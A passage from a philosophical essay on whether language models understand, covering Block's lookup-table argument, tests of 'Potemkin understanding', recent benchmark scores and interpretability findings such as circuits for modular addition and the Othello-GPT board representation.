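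Dennett holds that a system really has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour in this way. Many philosophers disagree, because a prediction can succeed for the wrong reasons. His test is still useful because it shows where an attribution of understanding fails. A pupil who understands place value should be able to solve 306 + 97 as well as 36 + 59. If she keeps making mistakes when a number contains a zero, we should stop crediting her with a full understanding, even if she explains place value well.

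### Six abilities

"What someone can do" is a vague standard for understanding, since a parrot can say "hello". Alison Hills's *Understanding Why* (2016) gives a much more precise account. To understand why something is so, a person must have a correct belief about the reason and be able to use the connection between the reason and the fact. Hills lists six abilities that go with this.

The gaps in a steel bridge give it room to expand. Steel lengthens as it warms, so a bridge 100 metres long grows by almost 5 centimetres when its temperature rises by 40°C.

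| Ability | Applied to the bridge |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation | Follow an engineer who says that the gaps let the steel lengthen on hot days |
| Explain it in one's own words | Say that without gaps the bridge would push against its supports in summer and might buckle |
| Work out the fact from the reason | After learning that steel lengthens in the heat, conclude that a long steel bridge needs gaps |
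| Work out a similar fact from a similar reason | After learning that some alloy barely changes length, conclude that a bridge made of it could have smaller gaps |
| Give the right reason for the fact | On seeing the gaps, say that they allow for expansion and aren't there to drain rainwater |
| Give the right reason for a similar fact | Explain why power lines sag more in summer |

A pupil who has memorised "because metal expands when it gets hot" can give the right reason for the gaps, and may pass for someone who can explain them in her own words. But she will probably struggle with the alloy. Telling understanding from repetition therefore depends largely on the similar cases.

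Much of the list involves explaining, but the explanations are all about bridges and power lines. No item requires people to say how they arrived at their answers. An engineer can do everything in the table even if she has forgotten, or misremembers, whether she first read about expansion in a book or worked it out from a stuck door. Hills's account therefore supports asking for a subject explanation but does not support the report version of the introspective standard.

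Some philosophers think that understanding a subject doesn't even require being able to explain it. Carvalho (2018) argues in *Overcoming intellectualism about understanding and knowledge* that how deeply someone understands a thing depends on how many tasks they can do with it. A physicist who can relate Newton's second law to the rest of physics understands it better than an apprentice who can apply it to only a few situations, but the apprentice still understands it. Explaining is another such task, and only some situations call for it.

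Carvalho mainly argues against Zagzebski and another philosopher, Duncan Pritchard, who both think that understanding requires being able to explain. Pritchard points out that people who claim to understand an event present themselves as able to explain it. Carvalho replies that this is a requirement for claiming to understand something, not for understanding it. He also warns of a regress, in which someone would have to be able to explain their explanation, then explain that one, and so on.

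The first reply is good. The regress is less of a threat, because someone could require people to explain why the bridge has gaps without requiring them to explain why metal expands. People accept that most explanations stop somewhere.

Suppose a bridge fitter always leaves narrow gaps when he installs steel on a hot day and wider ones on a cold day, because cold steel will lengthen more as it warms. He adjusts correctly for longer bridges and unfamiliar metals, but doesn't answer when an apprentice asks him why. Carvalho would say that he understands expansion gaps, and it would be odd to deny it. Hills could reply that he understands how to build bridges but has only part of what it takes to understand why they have gaps. That also seems right, since "why" is a request for a reason. Their disagreement is partly about which kind of understanding they mean, and neither view requires the fitter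 to describe his own thinking.

Carvalho's standard looks generous to machines. If doing something with a law is enough for some understanding of it, a pocket calculator might have some understanding of addition. But when he discusses perception, he says that a skill must differ from what a thermometer does, because someone exercising a skill adjusts to changes in the object or the surroundings. A thermometer that falls out of the soup onto the stove shows the temperature there, because it can't detect that it is measuring the wrong thing. Similarly, a calculator can't determine whether adding was the right thing to do. This is harder to say about a system that chooses for itself when to add.

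### A machine with every answer written down

Block's article contains the best-known objection to judging by performance. He writes about intelligence, which he explains as having thought or reason, but the argument applies equally to understanding.

Block imagines a team of programmers who list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might write down what his Aunt Bertha would say. A very simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue for the whole hour, whatever the judge writes, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes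 a clever pun, the programmers can identify which of them thought of it.

Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour is enough for intelligence, because intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. Anyone watching one of the games would think him brilliant until they found out about the second board.

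Block rules out only some ways of producing answers, such as finding them in a list. He doesn't require a system to work the way a human mind does, or in any other particular way. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and enjoy our films, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours. He says it would be crude prejudice to conclude from this difference that they aren't intelligent.

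One objection is that nobody could build the machine, and Block's own estimate of its size supports this. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that his machine only has to be conceivable. One conceivable exception is enough to refute the claim that intelligence simply *is* the ability to reply sensibly.

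He is right about that claim, but most people who judge by performance don't have to make it. They can treat performance as evidence of understanding, in which case the size of the table matters a great deal. There are only 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99, so a machine could easily store all the answers. There are about 10⁴⁰ ways to add two 20-digit numbers, and a network with a trillion adjustable numbers (10¹²) couldn't store more than a tiny fraction of them. If it gets randomly chosen sums of this length right, it must be calculating. Dennett trusted Turing's test for a similar reason. He assumed nothing could pass it without being able to do countless other intelligent things.

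Ruling out a lookup table doesn't establish that a system understands. An ordinary addition program can add 20-digit numbers without understanding why carrying works. It would fail nearly everything on a list like Hills's, which is a good reason to test several abilities rather than one.

One could also try to rescue the definition by excluding the table machine. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon thought that intelligence has to avoid the explosive growth of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. We could then say that a system is intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion. Block answers that anyone who makes this change has accepted his point, because the new definition includes a condition on what happens inside the system. He seems to be right, since dismissing the table machine because of how it finds its answers means judging it by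 more than its performance.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour is enough to show that it lacks intelligence, so we don't need to examine its inner processes. In support, one could point out that the machine can't tell the judge what time it is or react to smoke in the room. But Block had already suggested enlarging the table to include everything a robot could see, hear and touch, since its senses could distinguish only a finite number of situations in a given time. The enlarged machine would react to smoke, so if it still seems not to understand anything, its behaviour can't be the reason.

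Block is less convincing about another example, a computer that predicts what someone would type by calculating the movements of every particle in their body. He thinks this machine isn't intelligent either. Many people will be less sure, since nobody wrote its answers in advance and everything that happens in the person's brain has a counterpart in the calculation. The table is a convincing case of performance without understanding because it does so little during the conversation. The less a system resembles the table, the less we can learn about it from Block's argument.

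Turing wrote that when people hear how a machine could do something impressive, they tend to find the method "rather base", whatever it is, because it must be mechanical. Block's objection is different because he can say what is wrong with his table. Someone who dismisses every method because it is mechanical still needs to say what is wrong with the one in question.

### Defining a concept and using it

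Nobody can store every conversation, but a language model may have learned the answers to the questions that examiners usually ask. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) looked for signs of this. The title refers to the fake villages that Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

According to Mancoridis and colleagues, short examinations work for people because people misunderstand a concept in only a few of the endless possible ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A few good questions are enough to expose most human misunderstandings. The researchers call a set of questions that only a person who understands the concept would get right a "keystone". A keystone also works for models if they misunderstand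 concepts in the same ways as people. If models can go wrong in other ways, they can pass the examination without understanding the concept.

The researchers used definitions as their keystone, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku and the sunk cost fallacy. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write an example that met certain conditions, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

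After defining a concept correctly, the models misclassified about 28% of examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

The researchers doubled the classification figure so that guessing would score 1, and they report the result as 0.55. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The post also halves the writing and editing rates, which the researchers hadn't doubled. But the doubled figure has a sensible meaning. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, 0.55 means that it guessed on 55% of the examples.

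The post's other objections are more serious. Students also memorise definitions without being able to use them, so a correct definition is a less reliable sign of human understanding than the researchers assume. The researchers also didn't give the same tasks to people. They offer examples of mistakes that they think no human who understood the concept would make, but without human scores we can't tell how unusual the models' error rates are.

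This matters most for the harder tasks. On average, the models failed about 71% of the game theory writing tasks and about 16% of those on psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks required a table of payoffs, all different, with a specified number of outcomes in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Many economics students could define that idea and still get the table wrong. The psychology questions have a different problem. For the classification task, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and took the majority view of three psychologists as the right answer. A model that disagreed with them about whether a stranger was catastrophising may still have understood the concept.

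Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the objection that asking for one definition is too weak a test. They simulated a stricter test, in which a model also had to classify several examples correctly, and found that passing it made a model only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right. This is better evidence for their view than the definitions alone, although getting ten in a row right is a demanding standard.

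Researchers have also tested whether models agree with themselves. Each model wrote examples and non-examples of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but o3-mini, which its developers had trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. A model can be consistent and still be wrong, but someone with a fixed, mistaken idea of a haiku is closer to understanding haikus than someone whose idea changes from one question to the next.

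In a final test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. The error rate was 31%, which the researchers doubled to give a score of 0.62, and the reasoning models did no better than some of the others. The researchers also count a grading mistake as a misunderstanding. In their example, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then failed to agree with its own answer.

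All these figures come from models released by early 2025. There don't seem to be published results for 2026 models, which may do much better, so it would be wrong to quote these error rates as current.

The study still gives a reason not to judge understanding by explanation alone. Because the models defined nearly everything correctly, their definitions revealed little about which concepts they could use. People who have one of the abilities on Hills's list usually have the others, so a teacher can test one or two and assume the rest. These models had some of the abilities without the others, and they were best at explaining. An examiner should therefore spend less time on explanations and more on new cases. She might ask about a bridge made of an imaginary material that shrinks as it warms. The correct answer is that the bridge would still need gaps, which would be narrowest in winter.

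Failure on a task doesn't always show a lack of understanding either. Many people know what a sonnet is but can't write one. Models also process text in chunks rather than as sounds, so they may struggle with near-rhyme for reasons that have little to do with whether they grasp the concept.

### High scores in 2026

Models have since become very good at tests that few people could pass. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch released the set in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version with 43 problems.

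Scores like this make it hard to maintain that models only repeat what they have read. They haven't ended the dispute, partly because a right answer can come from memory. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes reasoning from memorisation, in which a model reproduces almost exactly text it has seen and usually fails if the wording changes much. It notes that many questions in popular tests require only a stored fact or definition. Some models can also answer a question but not its reverse, such as naming an actor's mother but not naming the actor when given his mother's name.

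*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) found a pattern that fits this worry. Models had scored above 80% on most older reasoning tests, and nearly all the tests where they hadn't were recent. Their scores often dropped when researchers introduced a harder test. Perhaps the new tests were more difficult, or perhaps the models had seen questions from the old ones in training, but we can't tell which from the drop alone. The quick rise in scores on FrontierMath shows that a low score on a new test may not last long, but it doesn't show how a model achieved its earlier successes.

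It can also be unclear whether a score reflects the model alone or the model together with the software around it. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The extra software may have done part of the thinking, or it may only have helped the model keep track of information, as paper helps a pupil keep track of a carried digit.

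People who agree on every score can still disagree about what the scores mean. On Dennett's approach, we would credit Astra with understanding wherever doing so predicts its next answers well. Someone who follows Hills would want to see it explain its proofs and adapt them to similar problems. Bourget thinks grasping an idea requires a certain experience, and he would say that none of this settles whether Astra has it. Block would want to know how Astra got its answers, which he wouldn't learn from a higher score.

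## Can a system's inner workings show that it understands?

Block wanted to know how a machine arrives at its answers, and researchers can investigate this in a language model because they can record and alter everything it computes. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, tries to work out which steps inside a network produce its answers. It offers a way to judge understanding without asking the system anything, since an outsider can in theory find out whether a machine looks its answers up in a list or works them out from a principle.

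In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) base a criterion for understanding on a view many philosophers share, that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They look for three kinds of connection inside models. A model has conceptual understanding if it connects the many ways of referring to one thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects things with facts about them and keeps track when the facts change. It has principled understanding if it connects many facts through a rule that produces them all.

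### A bridge and a board game

The activations in one layer of a network form a list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Many researchers think a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Suppose a layer has only two activations, and the direction for "furry" is (0.6, 0.8). An input that produces the activations (3, 4) scores 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 for furriness, and one that produces (4, −3) scores 0.

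Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Beckmann and Queloz, text about the bridge in several languages and pictures of it all scored highly on this direction, and only that bridge produced the highest scores. Templeton and colleagues then fixed the score at ten times its normal maximum. Claude would normally say that it had no physical form, but when asked after this change, it said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and described its orange colour and its towers.

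The experiment shows that this direction affects what Claude writes and doesn't just accompany mentions of the bridge. It is weaker evidence about what the direction does in ordinary use, when it is never nearly as strong. Researchers also disagree about how reliably their tools find directions that the model itself uses.

The finding about facts comes from Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it a board or the rules. Othello players flip lines of opposing discs by trapping them between their own, so one move can change many squares, and a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is where. The model still produced legal moves almost every time, even after an opening move the researchers had kept out of its training data.

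Li and colleagues then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the activations to represent one disc as the other colour, the model produced moves that were legal on the altered board but not on the real one. The model evidently represented the state of the board and used that representation to choose its moves.

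A sceptic could point out that we can also find jet streams in the numbers inside a climate model, which doesn't understand jet streams. Beckmann and Queloz reply that Othello-GPT stores the board in a simple format and relies on it to produce moves. But that reliance doesn't distinguish Othello-GPT from a climate model, since altering the winds in a climate model would change its forecast too. The simple format is a better reason to say that Othello-GPT represents the board, though the sceptic could still ask why representing something amounts to understanding it. Othello is also a small, closed world of 64 squares, and even there the model seems to rely less on its stored board near the end of a game.

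### Adding on a circle

Beckmann and Queloz's main example of principled understanding is a network that learned modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12.

A network can add hours on a clock by treating numbers as positions on a circle. If each hour is 30°, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Turning through both angles gives 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. The numbers wrap around, so the network needs no separate step to subtract 12.

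The network can't turn anything, but it can multiply and add coordinates. On a circle of radius 1, the point at angle *a* has the coordinates cos *a* and sin *a*, so 9 is at (0, −1) and 5 is at (−0.87, 0.5). Two formulas from school trigonometry then give the coordinates of the sum:

- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

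The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, so the answer is 2.

To choose this answer, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. The correct answer, 2, gets a score of 1, but 1 and 3 each get 0.87, so a small error could make the network choose one of them. A second circle, on which each hour is 150°, reduces this risk because 1 and 3 each score −0.87 there. When the network adds the scores from both circles, the correct answer has a total of 2, its neighbours have 0, and no other number has more than 1.

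*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports that a small network trained to add modulo 113 used this method, with five circles. The researchers had trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums without giving it a rule. When they removed the circles' contribution to its output, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything else, it did slightly better than before.

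Before it learned this method, the network spent its first 1,400 passes through the examples memorising them, and it did badly on all other sums. Its scores then barely changed until about pass 9,400, but Nanda and colleagues found that it was building the circles during this time. They knew because, as training went on, removing the circles did more and more harm to its performance on examples it had previously answered from memory. Over the next few thousand passes, the network discarded the memorised answers and its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call "grokking".

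The change happened because training penalised the network for using large weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Memorising and rotating both gave the right answers to the examples, but rotating needed smaller weights. Networks that Nanda and colleagues trained without this penalty, or something similar, never made this change.

An examiner who tested the network only on its training examples would have missed the change, because the network got them right before and after. Testing it on new sums would have revealed the change, but only thousands of passes after the circles had begun to form. In this case, looking inside the network gave the researchers earlier evidence than its performance did, and showed them what it had started doing.

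### Circles in language models

A network that only does modular addition might be a special case. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) looked for circular representations of numbers in three general language models that could add numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its positions on circles of 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps and along a line. The numbers 14 and 24 share a position on the 10-step circle because they end in the same digit. They are 36° apart on the 100-step circle, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart there, so the smaller circles help to distinguish neighbouring numbers.

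To test whether the models use these positions, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number. They then replaced the activations for that number with ones calculated from the right number's positions on the circles and the line. At the most effective layer, this pushed GPT-J towards the right answer 86% as strongly as inserting the right number's real activations. A general-purpose summary of the activations, containing as many values, was 73% as effective.

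GPT-J's mistakes fit this account. In a forum post about the work, Subhash Kantamneni reports that about 74% of the model's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. This makes sense if the last digit comes from a circle on which numbers 10 apart share a position. But a pupil who forgets to carry the one also ends up 10 short, so a teacher who saw only the wrong answers might conclude that GPT-J adds by carrying.

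Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step in which the model combines the two numbers. They also found weaker evidence for their account in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest that rotation may be one of several methods that models use together.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) came closer to finding that step in Llama, using questions such as which month is six months after August. Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though language models represent the months on a circle, which might suggest that it would move six places around the circle. It uses the same method for weekdays and hours.

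The researchers, most of them at the AI company Goodfire, tested this by moving activations from one question to another. When they inserted activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they inserted activations from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Totals of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but activations from month questions with those totals led to different numbers, so Llama had calculated the total before converting it to a month.

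Much of this addition takes place in 28 neurons (single units of the network), about 0.2% of the neurons in their part of one layer. When the researchers switched them off, Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition fell from 95% to 24%. When they switched off all the other neurons in that part instead, accuracy fell only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that each handle one circle, and they respond similarly across tasks. For example, one neuron responds to "seven hours after 06:00" much as it does to "seven months after June".

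Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the evidence compelling but incomplete. In one experiment, the researchers changed the month in Llama's answer by moving its total to a new position on the circles, but they had to make the circles many times larger than normal. The neuron and swapping experiments don't have this weakness. But all the experiments used a single model, and the researchers haven't worked out how it turns 14 into February.

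### A principle the network can't state

Nanda's network outputs only numbers from 0 to 112, so it can't explain how it adds or why its answers are right. Beckmann and Queloz still think its circuit satisfies the main conditions that philosophers set for understanding why something is so. The circuit relies on facts of geometry, brings thousands of sums under one principle, and gives the right answer to sums that were not in its training data. If they are right, a system can understand without being able to report anything.

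A pocket calculator seems to meet the same conditions, though. It too has a compact circuit that relies on facts and works for new sums, yet few people think it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz could say that the network learned its principle from examples, while engineers built the calculator's in. But if an engineer copied the network's weights into a new machine, the copy would work exactly the same way, and it would be strange if only the original understood.

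Llama's circuit is a better candidate for understanding, because Llama uses it for more than sums. Like the pupil who carried 60 minutes over as an hour, Llama applies what it has learned to new problems, about months, weekdays and hours. The experiments show that it uses the same addition for sums and for all three of these. A calculator can answer a question about August only after someone else has recognised that it is a sum.

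This doesn't give Llama every ability on Hills's list. The circuit doesn't explain why addition works, and neither Llama nor a person needs to know about the circuit to explain that. So the findings support crediting Llama with some understanding of how and when to add, but they provide little evidence about whether it understands why its totals are right. They also count against the report version of the introspective standard. Claude's false report that it had carried the one showed that it couldn't describe its method, not that the method was poor.

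### Shortcuts alongside principles

Beckmann and Queloz themselves raise the most practical problem with their criterion. They note that finding a good mechanism in a model doesn't show that the model relies on it, because models run a "motley mix" of mechanisms side by side, some of them crude.

One example is a circuit that correctly identifies whether an argument is logically valid. Other parts of the model, which respond to whether the premises are plausible, can outweigh it. As a result, the model is less likely to accept a valid argument that starts from "All apples are vegetations" than one that starts from "All apples are edible fruits". Anyone who found only the logical circuit would overestimate how well the model reasons.

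Researchers disagree even about how language models do arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) claims that models use a "bag of heuristics", and it describes neurons that respond to particular ranges or patterns of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single method. The two accounts are closer than they sound, since a set of circles that each contribute part of an answer could be called one method or several tricks.

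One reply is that people use shortcuts too, and that a doctor can understand medicine even if she sometimes goes by a rule of thumb. Beckmann and Queloz accept this, but think that people have a distinctive ability to override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that explain a lot. People sometimes do this, but they can't deliberately override a shortcut they don't know they are using. The shoppers who chose the rightmost stockings, for example, denied that position had influenced them.

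Asking which mechanisms produce a model's answers on a particular task is more useful than asking whether the model as a whole understands. Llama's 86% accuracy with only the 28 neurons left in that part of the layer is the kind of evidence needed, because it shows how well the good mechanism performs without the other neurons there. Beckmann and Queloz report that Jack Merullo and colleagues took a broader approach, removing the weights that matter only for a few specific inputs. The model got worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically and to answer questions about a text it was given. This suggests that researchers can partly separate memorised material from more general methods, though it doesn't tell them which of the two produced a given answer.

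### Deciding which mechanisms count

Researchers have to supply the categories "principle" and "shortcut" themselves when they inspect a network, so one could object that the inspection only confirms what they already believed about understanding. Beckmann and Queloz do begin by assuming that understanding consists in grasping connections. Someone who thinks that it requires conscious experience, as Bourget does, could accept every finding in this section without being persuaded that the network understands.

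The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever researchers name a concept. Suppose they train a probe on sentences that mention politicians and sentences that don't. The probe may learn to detect politicians, people in general, or anything political, and the researchers can tell which only if they choose their examples carefully.

Every standard of understanding requires some decision of this kind. Judging by performance, for example, requires someone to choose the questions. The decision needn't be arbitrary, because whether a mechanism counts as a "principle" depends on what it enables the network to do. People who disagree about the word "understanding" can still agree that a network that memorised its sums will fail on new ones, while one that adds by rotation will succeed. They can also agree on what will happen if someone removes the circles.

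But this reply makes the criterion depend on performance. We prefer rotation to a memorised table because it works for sums that aren't in the table, and if it didn't, its elegance wouldn't matter. So inner workings are best treated as evidence about what a system would do in untested cases, and as a check on whether its past successes came from memory.

Insisting on one particular mechanism would also be a mistake. Kantamneni and Tegmark mention that other researchers found some small networks doing modular addition by a different method, which they named "Pizza" to contrast it with the "Clock" algorithm. Neither method gives a network a better claim to understand modular addition. Block made a similar point when he refused to dismiss his Martians just because their minds worked differently from ours.

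### Nobody inspects brains

Teachers credit pupils with understanding without examining their brains, and people did the same long before they knew what brains do. Insisting on inspecting a machine's inner workings can therefore look like the kind of double standard that Zerilli and colleagues criticized.

However, people do care about what produces a pupil's answers. Suppose a boy answers every question in an oral examination perfectly, and his teacher then finds an earpiece through which his sister has been dictating the answers. The teacher would withdraw his mark, even though his answers were all correct. She hadn't checked for an earpiece because she assumed there wasn't one, which is nearly always a safe assumption with pupils. Pupils have similar brains, have read a limited amount, and tend to misunderstand things in familiar ways.

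A language model may have memorised far more than any pupil could, so we can't safely assume that its correct answers show understanding. Nor can we assume that it can apply a concept it can define, because Mancoridis and colleagues found that models sometimes failed to do so. Looking inside a model is a way to make up for this lack of background knowledge, and it is much easier to do with models than with people.

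This reply justifies inspection as a source of evidence, but not as a requirement. If a model understands addition, it already did before anyone found the circuit. Requiring inspection before we credit a model with understanding would also exclude nearly everything models do. Nanda and colleagues say their analysis took a lot of manual work, and it covered only one task in a single-layer network.

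### Words without the world

Finding a circuit in a model would not be enough to answer an objection that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller raised in 2020. In *Climbing towards NLU*, they define meaning as a relation between language and something outside it, such as what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system trained only on the form of language (words as marks or sounds) cannot learn this relation.

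They illustrate this with a story about two people stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict their replies, though it has never seen the things they write about. It then cuts the cable and replies to one of them in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but when that person says a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with some sticks, it can't give useful advice because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

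The story's claim about what the octopus could say has held up poorly, since current language models give sensible answers to many practical questions that nobody has asked before. Its claim about meaning is separate. If meaning is a relation between a system and the world, examining only the system can't establish it, just as examining a photograph can't show which of two identical twins stood in front of the camera.

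Othello-GPT reconstructed the board from lists of moves alone, so training on form can teach a system a surprising amount about what lies behind the form. But if a warehouse had 64 lamps that switched colour by the rules of Othello, lists of the lamps someone pressed would be the same as lists of moves. A model trained on them would have the same activations, so nothing inside the model makes its representation about discs instead of lamps.

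One reply is that a model's training history determines what its internal states represent. According to Beckmann and Queloz, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that training selects these states for their effects and so gives them functions, much as evolution gave hearts the function of pumping blood. If a state has the function of representing the Golden Gate Bridge, then activating it for some other bridge is a mistake, and a state that can be mistaken about something is about that thing. On this view, Othello-GPT represents Othello and not lamps because its training data came from Othello. Bender and Koller could answer that training rewarded the model for predicting text, not for being right about bridges. The reply is most convincing where predicting the text depends on getting the facts right.

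Another reply is that models no longer learn only from text. Bender and Koller's argument is about systems trained only on text, and they allow that other kinds of data could provide some of what those systems lack. The Golden Gate direction in Claude responds to photographs of the bridge as well as to words about it. Searle would say that a photograph is just more symbols to the model, but a photograph of the bridge has a causal connection with the bridge that the word "bridge" lacks.

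Some philosophers deny that every concept needs a connection to the world. They think a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "man". This is hard to believe about "hamburger" but quite plausible for numbers. Nobody has seen or touched the number 9, and a system that handled all its relations to other numbers correctly wouldn't obviously be missing anything. Bender and Koller's argument, which philosophers call the grounding objection, is therefore weaker against a claim that a model understands addition than against a claim that it understands hamburgers.

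### More than one kind of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer suggest that the question "Does it understand?" may be too simple. Concepts, which they call the basic units of human understanding, let people learn from few examples and explain what they have learned. Language models may succeed by exploiting statistical patterns on a scale no person could manage. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether this might be a different kind of understanding, with its own strengths and weaknesses.

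Beckmann and Queloz would dispute part of the contrast, since they think models have something like concepts too. But they agree that models differ profoundly from people, and they want to replace the yes-or-no question with a comparison of particular abilities. On either view, finding a circuit can show what a model does, but not whether that is the same achievement we credit a person with when we say they understand.

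Whether we say a system "understands" has practical consequences, because people use the word to predict what someone else can do. A woman who works out that six months after August is February by adding 8 and 6 and subtracting 12 could almost certainly work out 14 modulo 12 once someone explained the notation. Llama answers 82% of such month questions correctly when the gap is no more than a year, yet Feucht and colleagues were surprised to find that it couldn't do explicit arithmetic modulo 12. Anyone who said that Llama "understands" the calendar in the same sense as the woman does would have wrongly predicted that it could.

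Llama can also get partway to an answer and then fail where a person would probably succeed. When it gave the wrong answer to questions such as which month is twenty months after October, the researchers could still recover the correct total (10 + 20 = 30) in 63% of their attempts. A pupil who wrote down 30 and then named the wrong month would get some credit for her working, but Llama's working was visible only to people who could read its activations.
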